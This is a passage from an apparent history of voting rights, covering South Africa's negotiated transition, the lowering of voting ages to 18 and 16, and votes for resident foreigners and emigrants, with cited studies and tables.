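The political scientist Elisabeth Wood argued in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that Black workers and township residents forced the change by making apartheid unprofitable. Employers had relied on cheap labour controlled by laws and police. Strikes spread from Durban in 1973, Black unions gained legal recognition from 1979, and in 1987 about 300,000 miners went on strike for three weeks. Township residents refused to pay rent, and young people fought the police. Firms invested less because they could not predict how the conflict would end. In September 1985 the chairman of Anglo American, the largest mining company, led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the exiled leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement.

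In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor must be able to overthrow the rich. The ANC could not defeat the South African army, but according to Wood it did not have to. The imaginary country from the discussion of 1832 shows why. A rich person's lifetime income there is worth 160 if the poor have no vote and stay quiet, and 136 under democracy with a 20% tax.

1. Suppose unrest cannot topple the rich but reduces their income for as long as they refuse the vote. Once it costs them more than 15%, refusing is worth less than 136 and they will concede.
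2. Suppose the two sides can also agree on a guarantee that keeps the tax at 10%. Democracy is then worth 148 to a rich person, and unrest that costs 7.5% is enough.
3. With the guarantee a poor person gets 13 instead of the 16 that full democracy would bring, but still more than the 10 of life without a vote.

Other pressures grew at the same time, which makes Wood's account hard to test on South Africa alone. The price of gold, the main export, roughly halved between 1980 and 1985. American banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and Congress imposed sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto. The economist Philip Levy judged in 1999 that sanctions did limited economic damage, and he gave more credit for ending apartheid to internal opposition, the system's inefficiency and the fall of the Soviet bloc. But the banks were reacting to the township revolt, so part of the foreign pressure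 resulted from the unrest that Wood describes.

The end of the Cold War helps explain the date. The ANC was losing its Soviet backers, and the government could no longer present the struggle as a defence against communism, so each side expected the other to be easier to deal with. On 2 February 1990, less than three months after the Berlin Wall opened, President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC. Nine days later he released its leader, Nelson Mandela, who had been in prison for 27 years.

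### The bargain

Formal talks opened in December 1991. When the National Party lost a by-election to opponents of reform, de Klerk asked white voters whether the negotiations should continue, and 68.7% said yes on 17 March 1992. His party had promised them a share in power and protection from simple majority rule, so, unlike the Swiss men who voted on women's suffrage in 1971, they did not vote on the change that eventually took place.

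The talks broke down in May 1992 over how large a majority the new constitution would need. In June about 45 people died in an attack on the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the police of helping the attackers and withdrew from the talks. Millions joined a general strike in August. In September soldiers of the Ciskei, a nominally independent Black "homeland", shot dead 28 ANC marchers. Mandela and de Klerk signed an agreement that month to resume negotiations.

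Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party and an ally of Mandela, then proposed "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire after a fixed time. He argued that the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy, and that white officials and soldiers could wreck a new government. The ANC accepted most of the idea, and in December 1993 the old Parliament passed an interim constitution with several guarantees for the people who were giving up control.

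| Guarantee | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Cabinet posts for five years for any party with 20 of the 400 seats, and a deputy president for any party with 80 | The National Party left the government in 1996 |
| Existing jobs and pensions for civil servants | The new government bought many of them out with severance payments |
| Amnesty for political crimes, on both sides | A commission granted it only to people who confessed fully |
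| Compensation for owners whose property the state took | The final constitution kept it, with wider scope for land reform |
| 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow | The Constitutional Court sent the first draft back in 1996 |

The outgoing rulers now had the commitment problem, since the majority could break its promises once it governed. They knew how weak constitutional protections could be, because their own party had packed the Senate in 1955 to get round them. The 34 principles addressed this by giving a new court the final decision. White South Africans also still owned most of the land and companies, and could send their money abroad if the new government broke the bargain. That probably protected them better than the cabinet posts, which lasted only two years.

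About 19.7 million people voted in late April 1994. Election officials had no time to compile a national register, so people voted by showing an identity document and had their hands marked with ink. The ANC won 62.6% of the vote and 252 seats, short of the two-thirds it would have needed to write the final constitution alone. The National Party won 82 seats, two more than it needed to appoint a deputy president. It also took the Western Cape with the support of many Coloured voters, a group it had removed from the common voters' roll in 1956.

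### The two decisions compared

The members of India's Constituent Assembly owed their seats to an electorate of a fifth of adults, but most belonged to a party with a mass following. In South Africa, the government and the ANC decided together. By 1993, negotiators treated a proposal as agreed if both supported it, even when smaller parties objected. White voters had a direct say only once, in the 1992 referendum.

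South Africa's insiders demanded so many written guarantees mainly because the National Party expected to lose control, whereas Congress in India expected to keep office. India's constitution also guaranteed compensation for property, pensions for the princes and existing terms of service for officials from the colonial civil service. Parliament amended the constitution in 1971 to abolish the princes' pensions.

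India's poor had little direct leverage in 1947, because Congress did not fear them and the British had gone. They had more leverage earlier, when Congress needed large numbers of people to protest and go to jail, and promised them the vote. Black South Africans used their leverage during the negotiations, and the strike of August 1992 showed de Klerk that stopping the talks would not end the unrest.

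The arguments against universal suffrage also differed. Indian opponents pointed to the ignorance of the voters. The National Party mostly argued that South Africa consisted of separate peoples, each entitled to a veto, and the ANC answered with its Freedom Charter of 1955, which said the country belonged to everyone who lived in it. India and South Africa both adopted one roll for all citizens, though India reserves seats for the lowest castes and the tribes. South Africa gave parties seats in proportion to their votes, so a minority could win seats without being named in the law. India's Assembly had rejected proportional representation partly because Ambedkar said illiterate voters could not number the candidates. South Africa's ballot paper in 1994 showed each party's symbol and a photograph of its leader, and voters only had to mark one party.

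## Lowering the voting age to 18 and to 16, 1942–2026

India's constitution of 1950 set the voting age at 21, which was also the age in Britain and every American state except Georgia. South Africa's election of 1994 admitted everyone aged 18 or over, after Nelson Mandela had suggested 14 and his party dissuaded him. Between those dates most democracies lowered the age from 21 to 18, and since 1984 a smaller group has lowered it to 16. An age test is easier to defend than tests of property, sex or race because nearly everyone eventually passes it. For the same reason, the people it excludes have little leverage, since 19-year-olds campaigning against a voting age of 21 can vote within two years and no longer need the change.

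### Old enough to fight

In October 1942, as Congress prepared to lower the draft age from 20 to 18, one of its members proposed a constitutional amendment to lower the voting age as well. The slogan was "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". Georgia lowered its voting age to 18 in August 1943, and Kentucky followed in 1955. Fish (2012), in *The Twenty-Sixth Amendment Enforcement Power*, counts more than 150 proposals for such an amendment by 1970. Only one got out of committee, and it failed in the Senate with 34 votes to 24, short of the required two-thirds. President Truman thought 24 would be a better voting age than 21, but his successor, Eisenhower, called in 1954 for lowering it to 18.

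The theory that governments extend the vote in return for military service fits poorly with the American record. The United States drafted men under 21 for the Second World War and Korea, but only two states gave them the vote in return. Public support for a lower voting age rose in wartime, from 17% in 1939 to 39% in 1943. By 1968 men under 21 made up about a quarter of American troops in Vietnam and 29% of combat deaths, and in September 1970, 69% of Americans agreed that people old enough to serve were old enough to vote.

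The slogan is a good argument for letting soldiers vote, but not for including 19-year-old women, who were not drafted. Richard Nixon, campaigning in 1968, said young people should vote because they were "smart enough to vote", not because they could fight. Senator Edward Kennedy supported this argument by noting that 17% of Americans aged 18 to 21 had finished high school in 1920, compared with 79% in 1970. Others hoped that the vote would keep students from becoming radicals, a mild version of the threat-of-revolution theory, though only 30% of the public believed it would. Support in polls did not always lead to support in referendums, and in 1969 voters in New Jersey and Ohio rejected lower voting ages.

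### A split court and two sets of rolls

Kennedy bypassed the committees by attaching a voting age of 18, for all elections, to the 1970 renewal of the Voting Rights Act. He relied on an argument by Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor. In 1966 the Supreme Court had upheld a part of the Act that let Puerto Ricans in New York vote even if they could not read English. Cox argued that if Congress could decide that literacy in English was irrelevant to voting, it could decide the same about being 21. The House accepted the lower voting age by 224 votes to 183, a margin that may overstate support, because removing the provision would have put the rest of the Act at risk. Nixon, now president, favoured the vote at 18 but doubted that an ordinary law could grant it. He signed the Act in June rather than veto all of it, and asked for a court ruling.

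The Supreme Court ruled in *Oregon v. Mitchell* on 21 December 1970. Four justices thought the provision wholly unconstitutional and four would have upheld all of it. Hugo Black's view therefore decided the case. He held that Congress could set the voting age for federal elections, but could override the states' voter qualifications for their own elections only to remedy racial discrimination. Eighteen-year-olds could now vote for president and Congress, but in 47 states they still could not vote for governor.

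States with a higher voting age for state elections than for federal ones would have to keep two registers and give younger voters a ballot listing only the federal races. After asking state officials, Senator Birch Bayh estimated that this would cost at least $10 million to $20 million nationally. New York City alone expected to pay about $5 million, while Indiana expected to pay only $170,000. Roughly half the states could not have changed their own constitutions before the 1972 presidential election.

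A federal amendment was quicker. It forbids the United States or any state to deny the vote to citizens of 18 or over because of their age. The Senate passed it by 94 votes to 0 on 10 March 1971 and the House by 401 to 19 on 23 March, according to the Heritage Foundation. The thirty-eighth state ratified it on 1 July, 100 days after the House vote, although many accounts, including the Heritage Foundation's, give 107. No other amendment has been ratified as quickly.

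The legal scholar David Strauss has argued that the Twenty-sixth Amendment was a cost-saving measure and not a decision by the people to enfranchise the young. Cost does explain how quickly it was adopted. But returning the voting age to 21 for every election would have saved the same money, and Congress did not try it. The Supreme Court's ruling in December 1970 also changed what a vote against the amendment could achieve. Before the ruling, legislators who voted no could keep young people from voting. Afterwards, young people would vote for Congress anyway, and a no vote would only annoy people who were about to become voters. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, had opposed the vote at 18 but now supported it, and opposition in the House fell from 183 votes to 19 in nine months.

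### Britain without a war

Britain had stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, so the argument that teenagers conscripted to fight should have the vote did not apply there. In 1967 a government committee under the judge John Latey recommended letting people sign contracts, own land and marry without a parent's consent at 18. A conference of MPs on electoral law preferred a voting age of 20, but Harold Wilson's Labour government chose 18 as part of a general redefinition of adulthood. Parliament agreed in 1969, with little public campaigning on either side.

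Britain was, roughly speaking, the first of the large Western democracies to lower the voting age to 18. Brazil had done it in 1934, although a minister told the House of Lords in 2026 that Britain had been the first country in the world. Canada and West Germany followed Britain in 1970, Australia in 1973 and France in 1974. These changes came too close together for anyone to tell how much was due to foreign example and how much to the student protests and longer schooling that the countries had in common.

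### Sixteen

Nicaragua lowered the voting age to 16 for its 1984 election, five years after a revolution in which many of the fighters were teenagers. Brazil's 1988 constitution, written after two decades of military rule, made voting optional at 16 and compulsory at 18. Ecuador made voting optional at 16 in 2008, and Argentina did the same in 2012. Iran, by contrast, raised its voting age from 15 to 18 in 2007.

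In 2007, Austria became the first European Union country to let 16-year-olds vote in all elections. The change was part of a coalition bargain between the Social Democrats, who wanted votes at 16, and their conservative partners, who wanted postal voting. Malta's parliament voted unanimously in 2018 to lower the voting age to 16. In the 2024 elections to the European Parliament, 16-year-olds could vote in Austria, Belgium, Germany and Malta, and 17-year-olds could vote in Greece.

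The British government let the Scottish Parliament set the rules for the 2014 referendum on independence, and the governing Scottish National Party lowered the voting age to 16. In an Electoral Commission survey, 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had voted, compared with 54% of people aged 18 to 24. Ruth Davidson, the leader of the Scottish Conservatives, had opposed votes at 16 but changed her mind after seeing the campaign. Her party had no obvious reason to expect teenagers' votes, so her change of mind looks like persuasion rather than political calculation. In 2015 the Scottish Parliament unanimously extended the rule to its own elections and to local ones.

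### Do they vote, and do they know enough?

The political scientist Mark Franklin argued in 2004 that 18 is a bad age to start voting. If a country votes every four years, people who can vote from 18 get their first chance at 20 on average, when many have just left home and know nobody who votes. With a voting age of 16, the average falls to 18, and half of new voters get their first chance before they turn 18, while most still live with their parents. Franklin expected these younger voters to vote more and to keep the habit.

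The first good test of turnout at 16 came from Austria. Zeglovits and Aichholzer (2014), in *Are People More Inclined to Vote at 16 than at 18*, compared first-time voters of different ages using official records of who cast a ballot, since people sometimes say they voted when they didn't. The data covered a sample of 5,411 people aged 16 to 25 in Vienna and all 3,304 in the town of Krems.

| Election | Turnout, aged 16–17 | Turnout, aged 18–20 | Turnout, all voters |
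|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 2010 | 64.2% | 56.3% | 67.6% |
| Krems, 2012 | 56.3% | 46.3% | 62.6% |

Each was the second such election since the change, so novelty probably does not explain the gap, but schooling might. Austria expanded civic education when it lowered the age, and Confrontations Europe (2026) describes a large campaign before the 2008 election, with projects and mock elections in schools. The lists are not enough to separate the effect of a lower age from that of better preparation.

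The main study of young voters' competence, *Voting at 16* (Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger, 2012), surveyed 805 Austrians, 263 of them aged 16 to 25, just before the 2009 European election. It measured their interest in politics, their willingness to take part outside elections, and their knowledge, judged by whether they placed the Social Democrats to the left of three other parties. The under-18s were about as interested as other young people. They knew somewhat less, though the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with people aged 22 to 25. They did no worse than older voters at choosing parties that matched their own views.

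Only some of the 263 people surveyed were under 18, and so small a sample can miss a real difference, so the study is better evidence against a large gap in competence than against a modest one. Its under-18s also rated themselves less likely to vote than people aged 18 to 21 did (5.91 against 6.24 on a scale of 0 to 10). This conflicts with the turnout lists, which are better evidence because they record what people did. The results on competence were less encouraging in Norway, which let 16-year-olds vote in some municipalities in 2011. Under-18s there scored lower on political maturity, and having the vote did not close the gap.

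It is harder to tell whether the habit lasts. Eichhorn and Huebner (2025), in *Longer‐Term Effects of Voting at Age 16*, surveyed 863 people aged 16 to 31 after the Scottish election of 2021. They could compare people of similar ages because Britain's general elections kept the limit of 18. A Scot who turned 16 in April 2017 could vote in that May's council elections, but one who turned 16 that summer had to wait until the general election of December 2019, at 18. Those who got their first vote at 16 or 17 reported higher turnout in 2021 than those who got it later, up to seven years after the change and after allowing for family background, friends and civic education. They were no more likely to sign petitions, protest or take part in other ways.

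People in this survey reported their own voting, and Eichhorn and Huebner did not follow the same individuals over time. Many of the people who began voting at 16 or 17 did so in the 2014 referendum, which engaged Scots of every age. Still, a 2025 review for the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust finds the same pattern of higher turnout in several Latin American countries. The evidence so far points to a modest gain in turnout and no visible harm.

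### Britain's bill and New Zealand's ruling

Labour promised votes at 16 in its 2024 manifesto. Its Representation of the People Bill would add about 1.7 million people to the electorate for the House of Commons. In March 2026 MPs defeated an attempt to block the bill by 407 votes to 105, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), and they passed it on 2 September. The Lords approved it in principle on 14 September and are still examining it line by line. UK Parliament's *Amendment 251 to Representation of the People Bill* is a proposal that peers have yet to consider.

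Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, objected that the UK government's bill to lower the voting age would let people vote at 16 but not stand for election until 18, and he wanted a referendum first. Baroness Taylor, the minister, replied that voters had already approved the change by electing Labour, and that it would bring Westminster into line with Scotland and Wales (Llewelyn, *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*).

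Consistency is a weak argument for either side, because the other age limits are themselves inconsistent. A British 16-year-old can pay income tax and join the army with a parent's consent, but cannot go into combat, sit on a jury, buy alcohol or, in England and Wales since 2023, marry. In 1969 Parliament lowered the voting age along with the age for most other adult rights, whereas this time it would lower the voting age almost alone. Supporters can answer that many of the other limits protect young people from harm, and that voting does not endanger the voter. The main question is then competence, where John Adams's point that any age limit is partly arbitrary still holds. The Austrian evidence suggests that 16 is no worse a limit than 18, but does not establish how low the limit should go.

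Since 2015, Scottish officials have run elections with different voting ages, an arrangement that American states tried to avoid in 1971. Their ability to manage this suggests that concern about cost alone would not have been enough to get the Twenty-sixth Amendment ratified.

New Zealand kept its voting age at 18 after a court ruling against it, which Parliament could ignore without consequence. In November 2022 the Supreme Court declared the age inconsistent with the country's Bill of Rights, which forbids age discrimination against people aged 16 and over. The court could not change the law, and lowering the age for general elections needs the votes of three-quarters of MPs or a referendum. The Labour government dropped that plan in March 2023 and introduced a bill for local elections only, which needed an ordinary majority. Labour lost power that October, and the new government withdrew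 the bill in January 2024. Because the age remained the same for all elections, officials did not have to manage separate rolls, and MPs had no constituents who could vote in local elections but were too young to vote in general ones.

### Did the parties gain?

Opponents of nearly every reduction have accused the government of seeking votes, as the party-advantage theory would predict. Baroness Coffey made this charge in the Lords and also warned the government to "be careful what you wish for", because polls showed many young people leaning to Reform or the Greens. Taylor replied that critics could not claim both that the government was seeking votes and that other parties would gain them, but the two claims are compatible. Bismarck sought votes from a wider franchise and misjudged who would get them.

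| Change | Who carried it | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 18, 1969 | Labour | Lost the 1970 election |
| Nicaragua, 16, 1984 | The Sandinistas | Won in 1984, lost in 1990 |
| Argentina, 16, 2012 | Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's Peronists | Lost the presidency in 2015 |
| Scotland, 16, 2013 | Scottish National Party | Lost the 2014 referendum |
| Germany, 16 for European elections, 2022 | Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats | The Greens fell from 34% of voters aged 18–24 in 2019 to 11% of those aged 16–24 in 2024 |

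These results mostly reflect how everyone else voted, so they cannot show that teenagers turned against the governments that had given them the vote. Still, the advantage expected from young voters was too small or too unreliable to protect a government. In the United States, many Democrats had hoped young people would vote against the Vietnam War, but about half of voters under 30 chose Nixon in 1972. In Scotland, a much-quoted poll found that 71% of 16- and 17-year-olds had voted for independence, but it interviewed only 14 people of that age.

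The number of votes at stake is small. If half of Britain's 1.7 million new voters turned out and Labour led among them by 20 points, a larger lead than in recent polls, the party would gain a net 170,000 votes. That is an average of about 260 per constituency, enough to change only the closest seats. The small effect also makes the change easier for opponents to accept, and the Conservative front bench in the Lords has said it will not oppose the lower age.

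Teenagers therefore gained the vote mostly because politicians saw little to lose by granting it, while youth organisations and schools argued for it. Existing voters have been less willing when asked in referendums. Danes rejected a voting age of 18 by almost four to one in 1969 and accepted it only in 1978. In Luxembourg's June 2015 referendum, 81% voted against letting people vote from 16.

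## Votes for resident foreigners and for citizens abroad, 1800s–2026

In June 2015, Luxembourg held a referendum on a government proposal to let foreigners vote for parliament if they had lived in the country for ten years and had already voted in a local or European election there. Foreigners made up nearly half of the population, but 78% of the citizens who voted rejected the proposal. On the same day, they also rejected giving the vote to 16-year-olds. Luxembourg citizens living abroad could vote for parliament by post.

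Resident non-citizens pay taxes and obey the laws of the country they live in, but democracies rarely let them vote for parliament. External voting, in which people living abroad vote in the elections of their country of citizenship, has become common.

### Voting on first papers

Michigan was among the states that had let immigrants vote once they declared that they intended to become citizens. Immigrants could sign this declaration, known as "first papers", soon after they landed, and it did not oblige them to complete naturalization. In late August 1905, immigration officials at Ellis Island detained August Albert, a Michigan farmer returning from a visit to Saxony, and released him within days. Newspapers cited by Kennedy (2022), in *Voters in a Foreign Land*, reported that he had lived in the United States for 32 years and had voted for several presidents without ever becoming a citizen.

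Kennedy finds that non-citizens could vote in most states by the end of the eighteenth century, and that the right had nearly disappeared by the 1840s as immigration and hostility to it both grew. From the late 1840s it returned in a narrower form, for immigrants who had declared their intent to become citizens, as frontier states competed for settlers. Aylsworth (1931), in *The Passing of Alien Suffrage*, counts at least 22 states and territories that allowed it during the nineteenth century, with a peak around 1875. San Francisco State University (2017) gives a figure of 40 states, which covers every state that let non-citizens vote in any form between 1776 and 1926.

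Thirteen states gave resident foreigners the vote after the Civil War, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alien Suffrage*. Southern governments wanted new settlers and labour, and legislators wished to honour the immigrants who had fought for the Union. The federal draft of 1863 had applied to foreigners who had declared their intent to become citizens, which gives some support to the theory that states extend the vote in return for military service. But immigrants who arrived after the war gained the same vote, which fits the wish for settlers better.

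Kennedy attributes the end of noncitizen voting to renewed nativism, fear of corruption and wartime xenophobia. By the 1890s more immigrants were coming from southern and eastern Europe, and many Americans did not regard them as white and distrusted their politics. Ballotpedia, which tracks American ballot measures, dates the statewide votes to end or restrict the practice from 1894 to 1926. The First World War made German-born voters in the Midwest look dangerous. Immigrants had also lost the leverage that had won them the vote, since record numbers were arriving before the war in states that no longer offered it.

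Gunter shows that suffragists also campaigned, as part of their own movement, to take the vote from declared immigrants, those who had stated their intention to become citizens. The same party competition led politicians to give the vote to women citizens, mostly white, and to take it from these immigrants. In May 1919 Texas voters rejected an amendment that would have done both. Declared immigrants could vote in that referendum, but women could not.

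Arkansas put a similar pair of changes to its voters in 1920, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Voting and Voting Rights*. Most people who voted on the question approved the amendment, but officials treated it as lost because it had not won a majority of everyone who voted in the election. The state supreme court later changed its view of that rule, and the amendment took effect in 1926. Arkansas was the last state to let non-citizens vote, and Aylsworth notes that the 1928 national election was the first in over a century in which no non-citizens could vote.

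### Local votes, and a few national ones

Ireland opened its local elections to all adult residents in 1963, when many more people were leaving the country than arriving. In 1975, Sweden gave the local vote to foreigners who had lived there for three years. About 60% of eligible foreigners voted in the first local elections in 1976, but only about 35% did in 2002.

New Zealand went further in 1975 and let permanent residents vote for parliament after one year in the country. Most immigrants could already vote because they were British subjects, and the law extended that right to other nationalities. Britain still limits voting for the House of Commons to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, so a Canadian who has recently moved to Leeds can vote but a French citizen who has lived there for thirty years cannot.

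The Netherlands extended the local vote to foreigners with unusually little conflict. Earnest (2005), in *Political Incorporation and Historical Institutionalism*, describes how Rotterdam in 1979 and Amsterdam in 1981 let foreigners vote locally, to draw them into civic life. The main parties of left, centre and right then supported a national law giving the local vote to foreigners with five years' residence, who first voted in 1986. Immigrants had hardly campaigned for it. In Belgium, immigrants' associations did campaign, and nearly a dozen bills failed in the 1970s and 1980s before parliament agreed in 2004. This difference doesn't show that campaigning hurt the cause, since people are more likely to campaign where politicians have refused them.

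In 1992 the Maastricht treaty required each member state of the European Union to let citizens of the others vote in its local and European elections. Each government that extended the vote in this way gained the same right for its own citizens living in other member states. Turkey and Morocco were not parties to the treaty, so whether their citizens can vote still depends on national law. Preuss (2012), a legal opinion for the parliament of the German city-state of Bremen, found that 12 of the 27 member states had given residents from outside the Union a vote in local elections.

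### The German people and the people of Germany

Germany is not among the twelve because its Constitutional Court ruled against such votes in 1990. In February 1989 Schleswig-Holstein had offered a local vote, on the basis of reciprocity, to citizens of Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Hamburg's law covered every foreigner with eight years' residence and a permanent permit, but only for district assembly elections. Christian Democratic members of the federal parliament challenged both laws, and no foreigner ever voted under either.

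Hanschmann explains the judges' reasoning in *Rechtliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (kommunales Ausländerwahlrecht)*, an expert statement for the German parliament. The constitution derives all state authority from "the people", which the judges took to mean German nationals and a few others whom the constitution treats as equivalent. Because the article on local government uses the same word, they gave it the same meaning there. Town councils exercise state authority, which, on this reading, an election that includes foreign voters cannot give them.

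The judges accepted the democratic ideal that those permanently subject to a state's power should share in controlling it. Their remedy was to ease naturalisation so that more residents could become German. They also left open whether parliament could amend the constitution, and in 1992 it did so to let citizens of the European Union vote in local elections. Hanschmann argues that such developments have refuted the court's premises. This objection is strong, because if Danes can help elect a council without destroying its legitimacy, it is hard to see why Turks could not.

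An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses, though, and later bills to widen the vote have failed to win a majority, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. Bremen tried again by ordinary law, but its constitutional court, the Staatsgerichtshof Bremen, again said the proper route was citizenship law. The federal parliament has partly followed that advice. Since 2000 many children of long-settled foreigners have been German from birth, and in 2024 the usual wait for naturalisation fell from eight years to five.

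### New York and Estonia

In December 2021 New York's city council passed a law letting about 800,000 legal residents without citizenship vote in city elections. In March 2025 the state's highest court struck it down by six to one, because the state constitution gives the vote to "every citizen". As in Schleswig-Holstein, no foreigner had yet voted under the law.

American supporters of non-citizen voting often present it as the next extension of the right to vote. Hayduk (2025) places it in the same line as the Voting Rights Act and the Twenty-sixth Amendment. Non-citizens can vote in local elections in 22 places, mostly small towns in Maryland, according to *The Case for Restoring Immigrant Voting Rights in the United States*. San Francisco gave immigrant parents the vote in school board elections in 2016, on the third attempt. Voters in Santa Ana, California, rejected a similar plan in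 2024 after the mayor warned of lawsuits and the cost of a separate voting system, The Nation (2025) reports. In the same election, eight states amended their constitutions to bar non-citizens from voting. Ballotpedia finds that no statewide measure in either the earlier wave or the present one proposed to give non-citizens the vote.

Alarian and Zonszein, in *Conditional Enfranchisement*, conclude from two survey experiments that American voters' support for letting non-citizens vote depends on whether the non-citizens share their party preference. This applies the party-advantage theory to ordinary voters instead of politicians.

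Estonia is the clearest recent case of a country withdrawing the vote from resident foreigners. When it regained independence in 1991, about a third of its people were not citizens, mostly Russian-speakers who had settled under Soviet rule and their children. The 1992 constitution let all permanent residents vote in local elections. In March 2025 parliament voted 93 to 7 to limit that right to Estonian and European Union citizens. Some 80,000 Russian citizens and a few thousand Belarusians lost the vote at once. Stateless residents, mostly former Soviet citizens, could vote one last time that October. Supporters of the change said that citizens of a state at war with Ukraine should not help choose who ran Estonian towns. The people affected could do little to resist, since they had never been able to vote for parliament. In Texas in 1919, by contrast, immigrants who held first papers could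 vote on whether to take away their right to vote.

### When citizens agree to share

Earnest compared foreigners' voting rights in 25 democracies from 1960 to 2000, scoring each country by whether foreigners could vote nationally or only locally, and whether all nationalities or only some had the right. After allowing for other factors, countries that give citizenship to children born on their soil were four to six times more likely to let foreigners vote than countries that pass it on by descent. He reads this as evidence that old ideas of the nation still matter, and that global human rights norms matter less.

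The rule has large exceptions. Sweden, which passes on citizenship by descent, was among the first countries to give foreigners the local vote, while the United States, which gives citizenship by birth on its soil, has almost entirely withdrawn it. Earnest's later work gives international influence more weight, and *Expanding the Electorate* (2014) finds that it may explain when countries acted, while domestic conditions explain why the rights they granted differ so much. In *The enfranchisement of resident aliens*, which covers 1975 to 2010, he finds that different forces lead countries to grant the vote and to withdraw it. That fits the American record, where states gave foreigners the vote to attract labour and withdrew it amid suspicion and war. He also found support for left-wing parties a poor guide to these decisions, and his book *Old Nations New Voters* adds that national courts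 are not necessarily progressive on the question.

Swiss municipalities offer a closer comparison, because they share the same national laws. In the canton of Grisons each municipality decides whether foreigners may vote locally, and by 2017 about 30% allowed it. *Power Sharing at the Local Level* finds that municipalities with a larger share of foreigners, or with a large linguistic or cultural minority, were less likely to allow it. Those that had recently merged with a neighbour were more likely to, perhaps because the merger had already reopened the question of who held power.

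The Migration Policy Centre lists this study among three recent studies of Swiss local votes on foreigners' suffrage, along with one by Koukal, Schafer and Eichenberger. It notes that in comparisons between countries, too, foreigners are less likely to get the vote where the foreign population is larger. This fits Koukal and Eichenberger's argument, made about Swiss men voting on women's suffrage, that voters weigh how much influence they will lose. Foreigners therefore tend to gain the vote where they are too few to have much influence. But a large foreign population may also change how citizens feel about immigration, and it is hard to separate that effect from a calculation about power by comparing municipalities.

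Koukal and Portmann (2020), in *Political Integration of Foreigners*, found that once non-citizens could vote, Swiss citizens became more sceptical of further immigration but somewhat less hostile towards the foreigners already there. They also became more satisfied with their democracy.

### Voting from a distance

Soldiers in the American Civil War were the first large group to vote while away from home. For a long time, most countries that allowed voting from abroad limited it to soldiers and officials. From about 1990, it spread quickly to ordinary emigrants. In 2007 International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that studies elections, counted 115 countries and territories that allowed voting from abroad. Turcu and Urbatsch (2015) found that a country was more likely to adopt it after its neighbours had.

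Some governments post ballot papers to citizens abroad, and others open polling stations in embassies and consulates. The votes may count in the voter's old district, in a national total, or towards seats reserved for citizens abroad.

| Country | First election of this kind | How citizens abroad voted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2006 | By post, for 12 deputies and 6 senators of their own | Turnout of about 39%; the centre-left won 4 of the 6 senators |
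| Mexico | 2006 | By post, for president | About 33,000 votes; 58% for Felipe Calderón, who won 36% overall |
| Turkey | 2014 | At consulates, for president | Turnout of about 19%; 62% for Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who won 52% overall |
| Hungary | 2014 | By post, for party lists, if they had no address in Hungary | 95% for the governing Fidesz party, which won 45% overall |

Italy's law was the life's work of Mirko Tremaglia, a far-right politician who believed that emigrants were patriots and would vote accordingly. He was minister for Italians abroad when they first elected their own members of parliament. In that election, Silvio Berlusconi's right-wing coalition led by one seat in the Senate on the votes cast inside Italy. The emigrants' seats gave the majority to his opponent, Romano Prodi, so Tremaglia, much like Bismarck, had misjudged how the people he helped enfranchise would vote.

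Mexico's long-ruling party, the PRI, expected emigrants to blame it for having had to leave, and in 1999 its senators blocked a bill to let them vote from abroad. Congress passed such a bill in 2005, after the PRI had lost the presidency. Emigrants had to apply by registered mail and needed a voter card that they could get only in Mexico. Of some ten million Mexicans in the United States, about 41,000 registered. Participation grew after consulates began issuing the cards, and emigrants cast about 98,000 votes in 2018.

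Turnout among Turkish citizens abroad shows even more clearly how much voting arrangements matter. In 2014 they had to vote at an appointed time. The government later dropped that rule, and in 2023 more than half of them voted. About 60% of those who voted in that year's presidential run-off chose Erdoğan, giving him a lead abroad of some 370,000 votes. He would have won without them, since his overall margin was more than two million.

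Hungary is the hardest case to explain without party advantage. The borders drawn after 1920 left about three million Hungarians in neighbouring states, and nationalists had long wanted to restore the tie. In 2010 Fidesz let ethnic Hungarians there become citizens without moving to Hungary, then gave them the vote. They could vote by post, but people who had left Hungary for London or Vienna and kept a Hungarian address had to travel to an embassy or consulate. The postal voters had more reason to be grateful to Fidesz, which had given them citizenship. In 2014 postal votes brought Fidesz one extra seat, and it finished with 133 of 199, the minimum it needed to change the constitution alone. National feeling may well have been sincere, but it does not explain why the recent emigrants could not vote by post too.

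British emigrants gained the vote in 1985, for five years after leaving. Parliament raised the limit to 20 years and then cut it to 15. Harry Shindler, a war veteran who had lived in Italy since 1982, challenged the 15-year limit at the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 2013. The Conservatives promised "votes for life", and the limit ended in January 2024. Ministers expected about three million more people to qualify, but only about 190,000 overseas voters were registered for that July's election, fewer than in 2017. Officials count overseas ballots with the others in the constituencies where the voters last lived, so nobody knows how emigrants voted. Conservatives had once expected to gain from the change, but this was less certain by the time the law passed because many emigrants in Europe were angry about Brexit.

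### Incumbents and remittances

In *Emigrant Inclusion in Home Country Elections*, Elizabeth Wellman (2021) argues that governing parties in sub-Saharan Africa make it easier or harder for emigrants to vote depending on whether they expect their support. Several governments in the region have promised emigrants the vote without arranging for them to use it. In South Africa, the ruling African National Congress had kept most emigrants from voting until the Constitutional Court widened the right just before the 2009 election. The main opposition party won more than four-fifths of the overseas vote in 2014. Zimbabwe's government refused the vote to the millions who had fled its rule. In Ghana, a governing party that expected emigrants' support passed a law in 2006 to let them vote from abroad, over the opposition's protests, but the law has not yet been applied in any election.

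Money is the other motive scholars often cite. Mexicans abroad sent home more than $20 billion in 2005, and a government that depends on such transfers has reason to maintain ties with its emigrants. David Leblang (2017) found that migrants send more home when their country lets them hold dual citizenship. But that finding is about citizenship, and migrants had been sending money home for decades before any government offered them a vote. Remittances better explain why governments court emigrants than why only some let them vote.

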